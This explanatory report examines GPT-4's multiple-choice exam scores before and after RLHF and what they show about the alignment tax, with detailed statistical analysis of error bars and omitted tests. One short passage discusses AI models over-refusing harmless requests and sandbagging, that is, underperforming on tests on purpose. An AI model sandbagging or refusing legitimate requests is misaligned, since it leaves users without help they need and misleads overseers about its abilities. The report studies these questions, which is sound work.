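# GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF, and what they show about the alignment tax

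## Base models, RLHF and the idea of an alignment tax

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI trained it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produced a *base model*. Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some harmful requests. A central part of post-training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's multiple-choice exam scores before and after RLHF. The averages were almost equal, at 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

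Those two numbers became evidence in a debate about the *alignment tax*, the capability lost by making an AI system behave as people want. Some readers concluded that alignment doesn't reduce capability, and others concluded that a model's capability comes from pretraining. To judge either conclusion, one has to know something about what RLHF does to a model and what a test score can show.

### From base model to assistant

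A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also write more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, a short Python program and asked what one of the program's lists was for. In the sample they printed, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. It did answer the question in about half of its attempts.

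"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI reported using the same RLHF process for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, the model before it, but gave less detail, so the InstructGPT method is the natural guide. The method starts with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts to imitate such answers.

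Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate model learned from these rankings to give any answer a numerical score, r. Training adjusts the scores so that the gap between two answers matches the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people pick the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Formally, training minimises the average of

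−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ the other one, and σ the logistic function, which converts log odds into a probability.

Then comes reinforcement learning proper. The fine-tuned model writes answers to customers' prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score. Left alone, this process can go too far, because a reward model is only an approximation of human judgement and some text will score well without being any good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training maximises the average of

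r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the supervised model that this step started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero, so there is no penalty. The average of the log term over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

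The penalty limits how much training changes the model. The model that maximises this expression exactly gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. With β at 1, the better answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the worse. With β at 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. In either case, an answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero. Real training only approximates this optimum, but in the ideal case RLHF reweights answers the model could already produce. That gives some reason to expect RLHF to preserve exam knowledge but add little new knowledge.

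The penalty gives only partial protection, because it counts drift only on the prompts used in this step and ignores whatever supervised fine-tuning had already changed. Ouyang and colleagues found that raising β cut the reward substantially and still never fully restored two reading-comprehension scores that RLHF had lowered. Measuring drift from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results. They got better results by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe both remedies as "soft constraints" that discourage change in general, without singling out changes that harm other abilities.

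### Measuring the tax

Sun and colleagues also give the definition in its simplest form. Choose a set of tests, score the model before alignment, score it again afterwards, and subtract:

alignment tax = score before − score after

A positive number means a loss of measured capability, and a negative number means a gain, which some researchers call a negative tax or an alignment bonus. By this definition, the tax on GPT-4's exam average was −0.3 percentage points.

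The choice of tests can decide the sign. Take an invented model with these scores:

| Test | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Reading comprehension | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Truthfulness | 50 | 60 | −10 |

A researcher who runs only the translation and reading tests sees the average fall from 75 to 71 and reports an alignment tax of 4 points. A colleague who runs all three tests sees the average rise from 66.7 to 67.3 and reports a small gain. Both measurements are correct, but the three-test average barely changes even though each individual score changes more.

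In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked a small open model during RLHF. They found that translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved and then dropped, so the measured alignment tax depended on when they stopped training and which abilities they tested. GPT-4 improved after RLHF on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods. OpenAI found that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the model after RLHF was far ahead.

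An alignment tax figure also needs to specify which model is the "before" in the formula. Lin and colleagues started from a model that had already been through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, while the GPT-4 exam comparison starts from the base model. Two figures both called an alignment tax can therefore cover different stages of training.

### Where the term comes from, and why the size matters

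The phrase "alignment tax" first referred to something broader than test scores. The earliest known use listed in Wiktionary is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had framed the problem in terms of time, proposing in 2017 that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less.

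In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested a very light form of alignment, without RLHF, by putting 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test question. On two Python programming tests, this prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt. The format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did, which is a reason not to read much into small differences. The researchers headed this part of their paper "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

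Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, separated the costs that the word had come to cover. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) uses these names:

- A *performance tax* is a fall in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. This is the kind that exam scores can measure. Leike also suggests expressing it as extra computation. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the original, the tax is 100%.
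- A *development tax* is the effort and money that alignment takes: researchers, human labellers, computing. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Computing was a small part of that. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the main RLHF run for the largest model used under 2% of the computation that had gone into pretraining GPT-3.
- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 it was about nine months. Leike thought that by the time of writing OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three.

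AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides a safer system's ability to compete into performance, cost and date (how soon it can be built). A method can do well on one and badly on another, so an aligned system with no performance tax could still cost more or take longer to build.

Any form of alignment tax matters because it can tempt developers to deploy unaligned systems. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, says that nobody has a reason to do so if there is no tax. At the other extreme, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. Between these extremes, Christiano saw two ways forward: persuade developers and governments to accept the tax, or do research that lowers it. The entry treats "safety tax" as a synonym for "alignment tax", but the phrase is more useful for the part of the tax that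 comes from *safety training*, which teaches a model to refuse or handle harmful requests.

Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market where customers can switch suppliers easily, and that a company without rivals would still lose money by selling a weaker product. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator released with conservative safety restrictions. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though Leike points out that the products also differed in other ways. He thinks a much heavier tax would be tolerable if AI systems did alignment research. If the computing for that research came to 1% of the cost of developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise it only to 11%.

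A negative tax removes the temptation to skip alignment, but if RLHF makes models more useful, it may also bring in money and speed up the development of dangerous systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano responds that RLHF does not appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, and mainly makes systems more useful. One critic commented on the post that RLHF accounted for most of the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. They disagree partly about a factual question, which is how much RLHF adds to what a model can do, as opposed to how easily people can use it.

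### What it means to lose a capability

Test scores record a model's behaviour on questions presented in a particular form, while a capability is what the model can do with a suitable prompt. Researchers use better prompts or a small amount of extra training to bring out abilities a model already has, which they call *elicitation*. A lower score after alignment may mean that the model has lost an ability, that it still has the ability but no longer shows it by default, or that it is withholding it.

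A model loses an ability when training overwrites the parameters, the model's internal numbers, that the ability depended on. Lin and colleagues treat the alignment tax as forgetting of this kind. Sun and colleagues propose that this happens because an adjustment that makes the model safer can also move its parameters in a direction that makes it worse at something else. They don't attribute the whole tax to forgetting, and list poorly calibrated refusals and benchmark sensitivity among the other possible causes. Forgetting is also hard to prove, because a researcher who can't find a prompt that revives an ability may have missed one that would.

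GPT-3's list of multiple-choice options shows that a model can have an ability it doesn't display by default. On tasks submitted by their customers, Ouyang and colleagues could narrow the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without changing either model's parameters. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a *few-shot prompt*, which shows worked examples first. RLHF can also hide abilities. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came from their own instructions to reward humility. An examiner would give the answer no marks, but it is weak evidence that the model had lost the knowledge needed to answer.

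Safety training often aims to make a model withhold answers it may be able to give, such as instructions for making a weapon. This becomes a problem when the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Leike counts refusals of legitimate requests as a possible performance tax, since the effect on a user who needed an answer is the same as if the model were unable to give one. Comparing the model with a *helpful-only model*, which can follow instructions but has had little or no safety training, helps to distinguish withholding from inability. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. Better prompts are a weak check against sandbagging, since the model could give poor answers to all of them.

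The same doubts apply to the score before alignment. A base model given only a question may fail because it was poorly prompted, and a higher score after RLHF may then mean only that the model has become easier to prompt.

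## The GPT-4 exam test and its results

To compare GPT-4 before and after RLHF, OpenAI needed a prompt that would get exam answers from both a base model and an assistant. An appendix to the technical report describes the prompt and the rest of the exam method. A second appendix, with two short paragraphs and a table, uses the multiple-choice part of that method to compare the two models.

### From exam paper to score

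OpenAI used public official past papers and practice papers from 2022–2023 study books that it bought. For most exams, staff developed their method on one paper and ran a second paper once for the final score, so they couldn't tune the method to the scored questions. The Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program (MKSAP), an exam for doctors, and the semifinal of the US biology olympiad had no spare paper. For these, OpenAI used its settings from AP Biology, one of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high-school students take for college credit. The appendix doesn't name the model that staff used while adjusting the method. If it was the RLHF model, the prompt may not have been the best one for the base model.

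Some of the questions had appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data. To find them, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters and searched the training text for exact matches. It found matches for 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and none on the writing part of the SAT, a college admission test. The base model and the RLHF model share the same pretraining, so this overlap doesn't obviously favour either. Exam questions in the RLHF data would have helped only the RLHF model. OpenAI didn't check for them, but thought it unlikely that there were any because the RLHF dataset is so much smaller than the pretraining data.

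The path of a single question is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose the exam asks about price ceilings. The model receives this question at the end of a longer document, which has the title "Answer key". In the sample that OpenAI printed, for AP Art History, the document contains five solved problems. Each has a question, lettered options, a paragraph of reasoning and a closing line with the correct letter. The new question comes sixth, and the text breaks off where its explanation should begin:

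> Problem 6. A price ceiling set below the market price most likely causes
> [A] a surplus [B] a shortage [C] a rise in supply [D] no change
>
> Explanation for Problem 6:

The model continues the text with an explanation of at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. It writes one explanation per question, at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 1, the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. A temperature of 0.3 raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the model then picks the first about 79% of the time. Some randomness remains, so rerunning the exam could give a slightly different score.

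The last step is to extract the letter and compare it with the key. In most runs, OpenAI took the letter from the model's explanation. In others, including the text-only GPT-4 runs on the SAT and AP Chemistry, it showed the model the finished explanation and then asked for the letter separately, at temperature 0. OpenAI attributed this inconsistency to mismatched code that it noticed only after the tests, and expected the effect on the results to be minimal. It doesn't specify which procedure it used for the base model.

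The RLHF model used in the multiple-choice tests was a snapshot from March 1, 2023, thirteen days before GPT-4's release. By then OpenAI had spent months on post-training, which included supervised fine-tuning and a separate reward for handling unsafe requests correctly. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of this training, although OpenAI calls the two models "base" and "RLHF".

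### Why the prompt suits a base model

OpenAI prints one multiple-choice template and mentions no separate version for the base model, so both models presumably received the same text. That text resembles an unfinished answer key, so after five explained solutions, a base model's most likely continuation is a sixth. The examples thus get the base model to answer the question, which instruction training would otherwise do. According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4, the base model needs a carefully built prompt even to attempt an answer. The prompt prevents failures like GPT-3's tendency, described above, to respond to a question with a list of options.

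The examples also prompt the model to reason before it chooses an answer. An assistant may do this without examples because human raters like explanations, but a base model hasn't been trained on those raters' preferences. By giving both models the same examples, OpenAI removed much of the advantage that RLHF has in everyday use. The test is therefore a reasonable measure of capability, but it shows little about how either model responds to a question typed in without examples.

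Researchers who have since compared base and tuned models have run into the same problem. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, gives worked examples to base models and none to their instruction-tuned versions, so that misunderstanding the format isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, has the models continue a series of numbers because base models don't follow chat formats reliably.

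Using the same prompt for both models can disadvantage the tuned one. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), on a language model for cybersecurity, notes that instruction-tuned models often break the pattern of a few-shot prompt by opening with a phrase such as "Sure, here's the answer". A scoring program that looks for the answer letter in a fixed place may then miss it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested whether 41 open models can track what a character in a story wrongly believes, raises a similar concern about its own use of identical prompts. It reports a follow-up in which 21 tuned models received the material as questions, in the formats used in their training. If the answer-key format lowered the scores of GPT-4's RLHF model, the exam test understates what that model could do.

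Base models vary in how much they benefit from worked examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The base version of Qwen3-14B solved 97.7% without examples and 96.2% with them, while a three-billion-parameter Llama base model solved 56.7% without examples and 73.9% with them. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's base model usually scored only a little lower on medical multiple-choice questions without worked examples, though the prompt still announced that questions with answers would follow. A prompt's heading and layout can thus provide some of the guidance that examples give, and it is unclear how much of GPT-4's exam performance depended on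 the five solved problems.

### The scores

OpenAI reports scores for 28 exams or parts of exams. The table gives each score as the percentage of questions answered correctly and lists them from the largest rise to the largest fall. The last column is the score after RLHF minus the score before it, so a negative number indicates an alignment tax.

| Exam section | Base model | RLHF model | Change |
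|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 |
| USNCO (chemistry olympiad, local section) | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| AP Physics 2 | 62.2 | 71.1 | +8.9 |
| AP English Literature | 63.6 | 69.1 | +5.5 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| AP World History | 94.5 | 98.2 | +3.7 |
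| Certified Sommelier (wine theory) | 83.2 | 86.2 | +3.0 |
| GRE Verbal | 87.5 | 90.0 | +2.5 |
| AP Statistics | 60.0 | 62.5 | +2.5 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 74.8 | 77.1 | +2.3 |
| Introductory Sommelier | 90.5 | 92.2 | +1.7 |
| AP Biology | 98.3 | 96.7 | −1.6 |
| AP US History | 89.1 | 87.3 | −1.8 |
| SAT reading | 92.3 | 90.4 | −1.9 |
| AP US Government | 85.5 | 83.6 | −1.9 |
| AP Psychology | 98.0 | 96.0 | −2.0 |
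| MKSAP (medicine) | 77.9 | 74.7 | −3.2 |
| AMC 10 (mathematics competition) | 28.0 | 24.0 | −4.0 |
| AP English Language | 55.6 | 51.1 | −4.5 |
| AP Environmental Science | 72.5 | 67.5 | −5.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 | −5.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 | −6.3 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3 | 76.7 | −6.6 |
| SAT writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 |
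| **Average** | **73.7** | **74.0** | **+0.3** |

Thirteen scores rose after RLHF and fifteen fell. The averages were nearly equal because large changes cancelled out. Half of the sections moved by five points or more, seven up and seven down. Ignoring direction, the average change was 5.5 points. The median change was a fall of 1.7 points, even though the average score rose slightly. Without AP Chemistry, the average would have fallen by about 0.2 points.

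The score changes don't follow subject lines closely. Scores rose on both chemistry exams and fell on both economics exams, but the mathematics results were mixed. The RLHF model gained 12 points on the AMC 12 and lost 4 on the AMC 10, an easier competition from the same organisers. It gained 10 points on GRE Quantitative and lost almost 9 on AP Calculus BC. Many of these sections have only a few dozen questions, so chance could account for much of the change.

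The averages are simple means of the 28 section percentages, so a mathematics competition with 25 questions counts for as much as the MKSAP with 1,080. This is defensible if the aim is to cover many subjects evenly, but it means that 73.7% and 74.0% aren't the shares of all questions that the two models answered correctly.

In the main text, OpenAI says that GPT-4's exam capabilities "appear to stem primarily from the pre-training process" and that RLHF does not significantly affect them. The appendix makes a broader claim about the base model's capability in general, describing the two averages as "suggesting that post-training does not substantially alter base model capability". An average over multiple-choice exams supports the claim about exams much better than the broader one. Many people who cite the result also drop the hedges "appear", "suggesting" and "substantially".

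### What OpenAI left out of the comparison

The 28 sections in the before-and-after comparison come from a larger set of tests. OpenAI's main table of exam results has 34 entries, all for the RLHF model. Seven of them have no counterpart in the comparison: the bar exam, the GRE writing test, the biology olympiad, the Codeforces programming contests and three levels of LeetCode programming problems. For most of the AP exams, the comparison leaves out the written questions.

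OpenAI gives a reason only for leaving out free-response questions. It had given these to the RLHF model as plain instructions, and it judged that this method probably benefits from the model's ability to follow instructions, which makes it hard to compare the two models "on an even footing". This concern is sound, because a base model might respond to an essay title with a marking scheme or another title, and a low grade would then be weak evidence about its ability to write the essay. More worked examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap, and OpenAI included one high-scoring sample for essays. But its contractors graded the essays by hand, so each further attempt would have taken more time and money.

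The omission of free-response questions matters because GPT-4's free-response answers were often much weaker than its multiple-choice answers. With images included, the RLHF model scored 90% on the multiple-choice part of AP Microeconomics and 45% on the free-response part. On AP English Literature, it scored 73% and 39%. A multiple-choice comparison can't show whether RLHF made free-response answers better or worse. One might expect RLHF to affect those answers most, because its raters judge whole answers.

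GPT-4's best-known score is 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. OpenAI placed this in about the top 10% of test takers, but Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports later research that found this ranking relied on a group skewed towards people who had already failed. Outside collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and at Stanford ran the exam, and half of its marks come from multiple-choice questions that OpenAI could in principle have given to the base model. OpenAI also used the multiple-choice procedure for the biology olympiad, but with a GPT-4 snapshot from December 2022. The appendix doesn't explain why either exam is missing from the base-model comparison.

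Programming is a larger gap, since it requires a model to produce something that works instead of choosing among options. For Codeforces, OpenAI gave the RLHF model ten attempts at each problem in ten recent contests and calculated a rating. On LeetCode, the model solved 31 of 41 easy problems and 3 of 45 hard ones. There are no base-model results for either. For most of the standard academic benchmarks in the technical report, OpenAI tested the base model and gave no RLHF scores beside its results. The base model scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The exam results in one table and most of the benchmark results in the next therefore come from different models.

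### Questions without their pictures

GPT-4 can take images as input, and many exam questions depend on a graph or diagram. OpenAI tested the RLHF model on the exams twice, once with images and once with a text-only version that it called "GPT-4 (no vision)". The before-and-after comparison doesn't specify which version it used, but the scores make it fairly clear. GRE scores, for example, follow the formula 130 + 40 × the share of correct answers. The RLHF model's 67.5% on GRE Quantitative converts to 157, which is the text-only result. With images, GPT-4 scored 163. The same check works for other exams on which the two versions differ:

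| Exam | RLHF score in the comparison | Converted to exam points | Text-only GPT-4 | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative | 67.5% | 157 | 157 | 163 |
| GRE Verbal | 90.0% | 166 | 166 | 169 |
| USNCO | 63.3% | 38 of 60 | 38 | 36 |
| AMC 10 | 24.0% | 36 of 150 | 36 | 30 |
| AMC 12 | 32.0% | 48 of 150 | 48 | 60 |

All five match the text-only version, so the RLHF model apparently answered the questions without their images. OpenAI replaced each image with a tag containing a meaningless filename. A common failure on AP Statistics was to answer that there was no graph, so the correct option could not be determined. Such an answer earns no marks, while a guess sometimes would. RLHF might make these honest non-answers more frequent, in which case missing images would lower the RLHF model's score more than the base model's, but OpenAI doesn't report how often either model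 gave them.

GPT-4 can often answer exam questions that refer to an image without seeing the image. Nori and colleagues tested the text-only model on self-assessment papers for the US medical licensing exam. About 14% of the questions referred to a picture or chart. Given five worked examples, the model correctly answered 69.8% of these questions and 89.5% of the purely textual ones. It correctly identified the cause of one patient's heartburn from the written history, although the question referred to a photograph of the oesophagus that the model couldn't see.

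Across the whole comparison, however, images make more difference than RLHF does. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4 with images average 76.5% over the same 28 sections. That is 2.5 points above the text-only average, a gap about eight times as large as the reported difference between the base and RLHF models. Not all of that gap is due to the images. The multiple-choice part of AP English Literature has no images, yet the model scored 69.1% in one run and 72.7% in the other. Randomness in the sampled explanations could easily produce this difference of two questions.

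OpenAI doesn't state whether the base model also went without images. It presumably did, because OpenAI describes running the same benchmark on both models. The scores give mixed evidence. On AP Microeconomics, the base model's 90.0% equals the RLHF model's score with images, but on GRE Quantitative its 57.5% is far below the RLHF model's 82.5% with images. If both models worked from text alone, the base model's average of 73.7% should be compared with the RLHF model's 74.0%. If the base model did have images, its average should instead be compared with the RLHF model's 76.5% with images, which would mean a gain of 2.8 points from RLHF.

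Neither possibility would turn the average into a loss, but some individual results would change considerably. The fall on AP Microeconomics, the largest in the comparison, would disappear, and AP Art History would change from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of almost 9. Any single row of the table is therefore a weak basis for a theory of what RLHF damages.

### "Without active effort"

In both the launch post and the technical report, OpenAI attributes GPT-4's capabilities mainly to pretraining. In the launch post, OpenAI adds that RLHF does not improve exam performance and notes in brackets that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". This qualification changes how to interpret the whole result, but it is missing from the corresponding passage in the technical report.

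If the remark is right, RLHF as OpenAI would ordinarily have applied it did carry an alignment tax on exams, and the measured tax of −0.3 points is what remained after OpenAI had worked to reduce it. OpenAI doesn't say how large the original loss was, which exams it affected or how it was reduced. It withheld all details of the training method from the technical report, citing competition and safety. An obvious way to reduce the loss would have been to mix pretraining data into RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues had already done with InstructGPT. OpenAI might also have changed the training prompts, stopped training earlier or picked, from several finished versions, one that had kept its scores. According to the launch post, OpenAI uses its evaluation software to guide the development of its models, and one purpose is "preventing regressions".

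The method matters because a score can stay unchanged in two ways. One is to prevent the loss, for instance by limiting how far RLHF moves the model from what it learned in pretraining. This would probably protect many abilities, including some that nobody tested. The other is to let the loss happen and make up for it with extra training on the kinds of task being measured. In that case, exam scores could hold steady while abilities that OpenAI wasn't measuring declined. OpenAI did no training specifically for these exams, but it could still have trained the model on similar skills. Choosing among finished versions by their scores raises a related problem, because it favours the abilities that the scores cover.

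The remark calls for some caution because it is a single parenthesis in a product announcement, and it might draw on OpenAI's experience with earlier models as much as on GPT-4. But it fits what Ouyang and colleagues saw with GPT-3, and it is more credible because OpenAI volunteered an awkward admission about its own training method.

The exam test is therefore better evidence that a skilled developer can bring the tax on multiple-choice exams close to zero than that RLHF has no such tax to begin with. A developer who copied the basic method without OpenAI's additional measures might not get the same result. Those measures also took researchers' time and computing, so in Leike's terms, OpenAI may have exchanged a performance tax for a development tax. Exam scores can't measure how large that development tax was.

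## How large a change the exam scores could detect

An average change of 0.3 points could mean that RLHF did not affect exam ability, or that the exams had too few questions to detect its effect. Error bars would help to distinguish these possibilities. OpenAI published none for the comparison, but they can be estimated from its published scores and question counts. The totals, error bars and probabilities for GPT-4 below are this report's calculations from those figures.

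### The error bar on the average

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions the examiners might have set. Another draw would give a slightly different score, and the *standard error* measures how much the score typically varies between draws. The same reasoning applies to whole exams, since OpenAI could have picked a different set of 28 sections.

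The 28 changes have a mean of +0.3 points. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far individual changes lie from that mean, is 6.8 points. Dividing it by the square root of the number of sections gives the standard error of the mean:

6.8 / √28 ≈ 1.3 points

With 28 sections, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.05 standard errors to each side of the mean, from −2.3 to +2.9 points. The results are therefore compatible with a loss of two points or a gain of nearly three.

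This interval is probably a little too narrow, because it assumes that the sections vary independently, but all three parts of the SAT fell and both chemistry exams rose. For related questions, Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which allow the members of a group to rise and fall together. If the SAT, GRE, AMC, sommelier, chemistry, economics and AP English papers each form a group, the standard error rises to about 1.5 points.

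A statistical test can also miss a real change. Its chance of detecting an effect of a given size is its *power*, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With a standard error of 1.3 points, the exams would have had 80% power only if the true change was at least about 3.6 points. If RLHF had lowered GPT-4's score by two points, the chance of a statistically significant result would have been only about one in three.

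Researchers who want to show that two models perform equally well can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the whole interval around the measured difference lies within that bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares models this way. OpenAI set no such bound. Its exam results would pass with a bound of three points and fail with a bound of two, so they are good evidence against a large average loss but poor evidence against a small one.

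### From percentages to questions

Some of the largest changes come down to three or four answers. AP Calculus BC fell from 30 correct answers to 26 out of 45, and AP Microeconomics from 27 to 23 out of 30. The 12-point gain on the AMC 12 was three extra answers out of 25. If the two models' answers are independent, the standard error of the change in one section is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

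where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after RLHF, and n is the number of questions. For AP Microeconomics this comes to 9.5 points, so even a 13-point fall is only 1.4 standard errors. By convention, a change has to reach about two standard errors to count as statistically significant. By this formula, none of the 28 does.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because two models tend to find the same questions hard. A *paired* comparison takes advantage of this by comparing their answers question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, did this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and arrived at a rule of thumb for the paired standard error:

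√( p(1 − p)/n )

That is smaller than the independent version by a factor of about 1.4. It is only a rough guide for GPT-4, because Wang found exceptions when models reasoned step by step at a low temperature, as GPT-4 did in these exams.

The two formulas predict that if RLHF had no effect, the 28 changes would have a standard deviation of 7.9 points with independent answers and 5.6 points under Wang's rule. The actual standard deviation was 6.8 points, so chance could explain most of the variation and perhaps all of it.

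Counting every question equally, instead of every section, turns the small gain into a small loss:

| Exams | Questions | Correct before RLHF | Correct after RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKSAP (medicine) | 1,080 | 841 | 807 | −34 |
| Three sommelier exams | 979 | 804 | 827 | +23 |
| Other 24 sections | 1,279 | 959 | 963 | +4 |
| **All 28 sections** | **3,338** | **2,604** | **2,597** | **−7** |

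The overall share of correct answers falls from 78.0% to 77.8%, with a margin of error between 1.4 and 2 points. This figure is more precise than the average over sections, but 62% of the questions are about medicine or wine.

### Running the same model twice

Part of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

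A rough check is possible because OpenAI's text-only and image runs of the RLHF model amount to a repeat of the same test on exams that contain no images. Three of those exams have two different scores:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | RLHF model, text only | RLHF model, image version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 55 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| AP English Language | 45 | 25 | 23 | 24 |
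| AP Psychology | 100 | 98 | 96 | 95 |

On three exams, the RLHF model's scores differed between two runs by two, one and one questions. In the published comparison, its scores differed from the base model's by three, two and two questions. Much of the apparent effect of RLHF on these exams could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The repeated runs typically differed by about 2.5 points. If that held for all 28 sections, a rerun would shift the average by around half a point, enough to erase or reverse the reported gain of 0.3. This estimate rests on only three exams, and slightly different procedures in the two runs may have added to the differences.

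*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has wider error bars because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not across all similar questions, according to *New Report*, the announcement of the work by NIST, the US standards agency. A claim that RLHF preserves "exam capabilities" is about accuracy on all similar questions, so its uncertainty includes the choice of questions as well as variation between reruns.

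OpenAI used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes the answers more repeatable but doesn't necessarily make the test more precise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total uncertainty at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2 the model varied less between runs, but its expected score varied more from question to question.

### The medical exam

On the MKSAP, which has far more questions than any other exam in the set, the RLHF model gave 34 fewer correct answers than the base model, a fall of about three points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of that fall is 1.8 points, so the fall is 1.7 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

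A paired analysis might give a stronger result, depending on how many answers changed. Suppose RLHF turned L correct answers into wrong ones and G wrong answers into correct ones. The net loss of 34 is L − G, while the standard error, measured in questions, is close to √(L + G). The fewer answers changed in total, the harder it is to put the loss down to chance:

| Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Total changed | Size of the fall in standard errors |
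|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 178 | 390 | 1.7 |
| 115 | 81 | 196 | 2.4 |
| 67 | 33 | 100 | 3.4 |

The top row is roughly what independent answers would produce, and the middle row is what Wang's rule predicts. OpenAI's published totals are consistent with all three rows.

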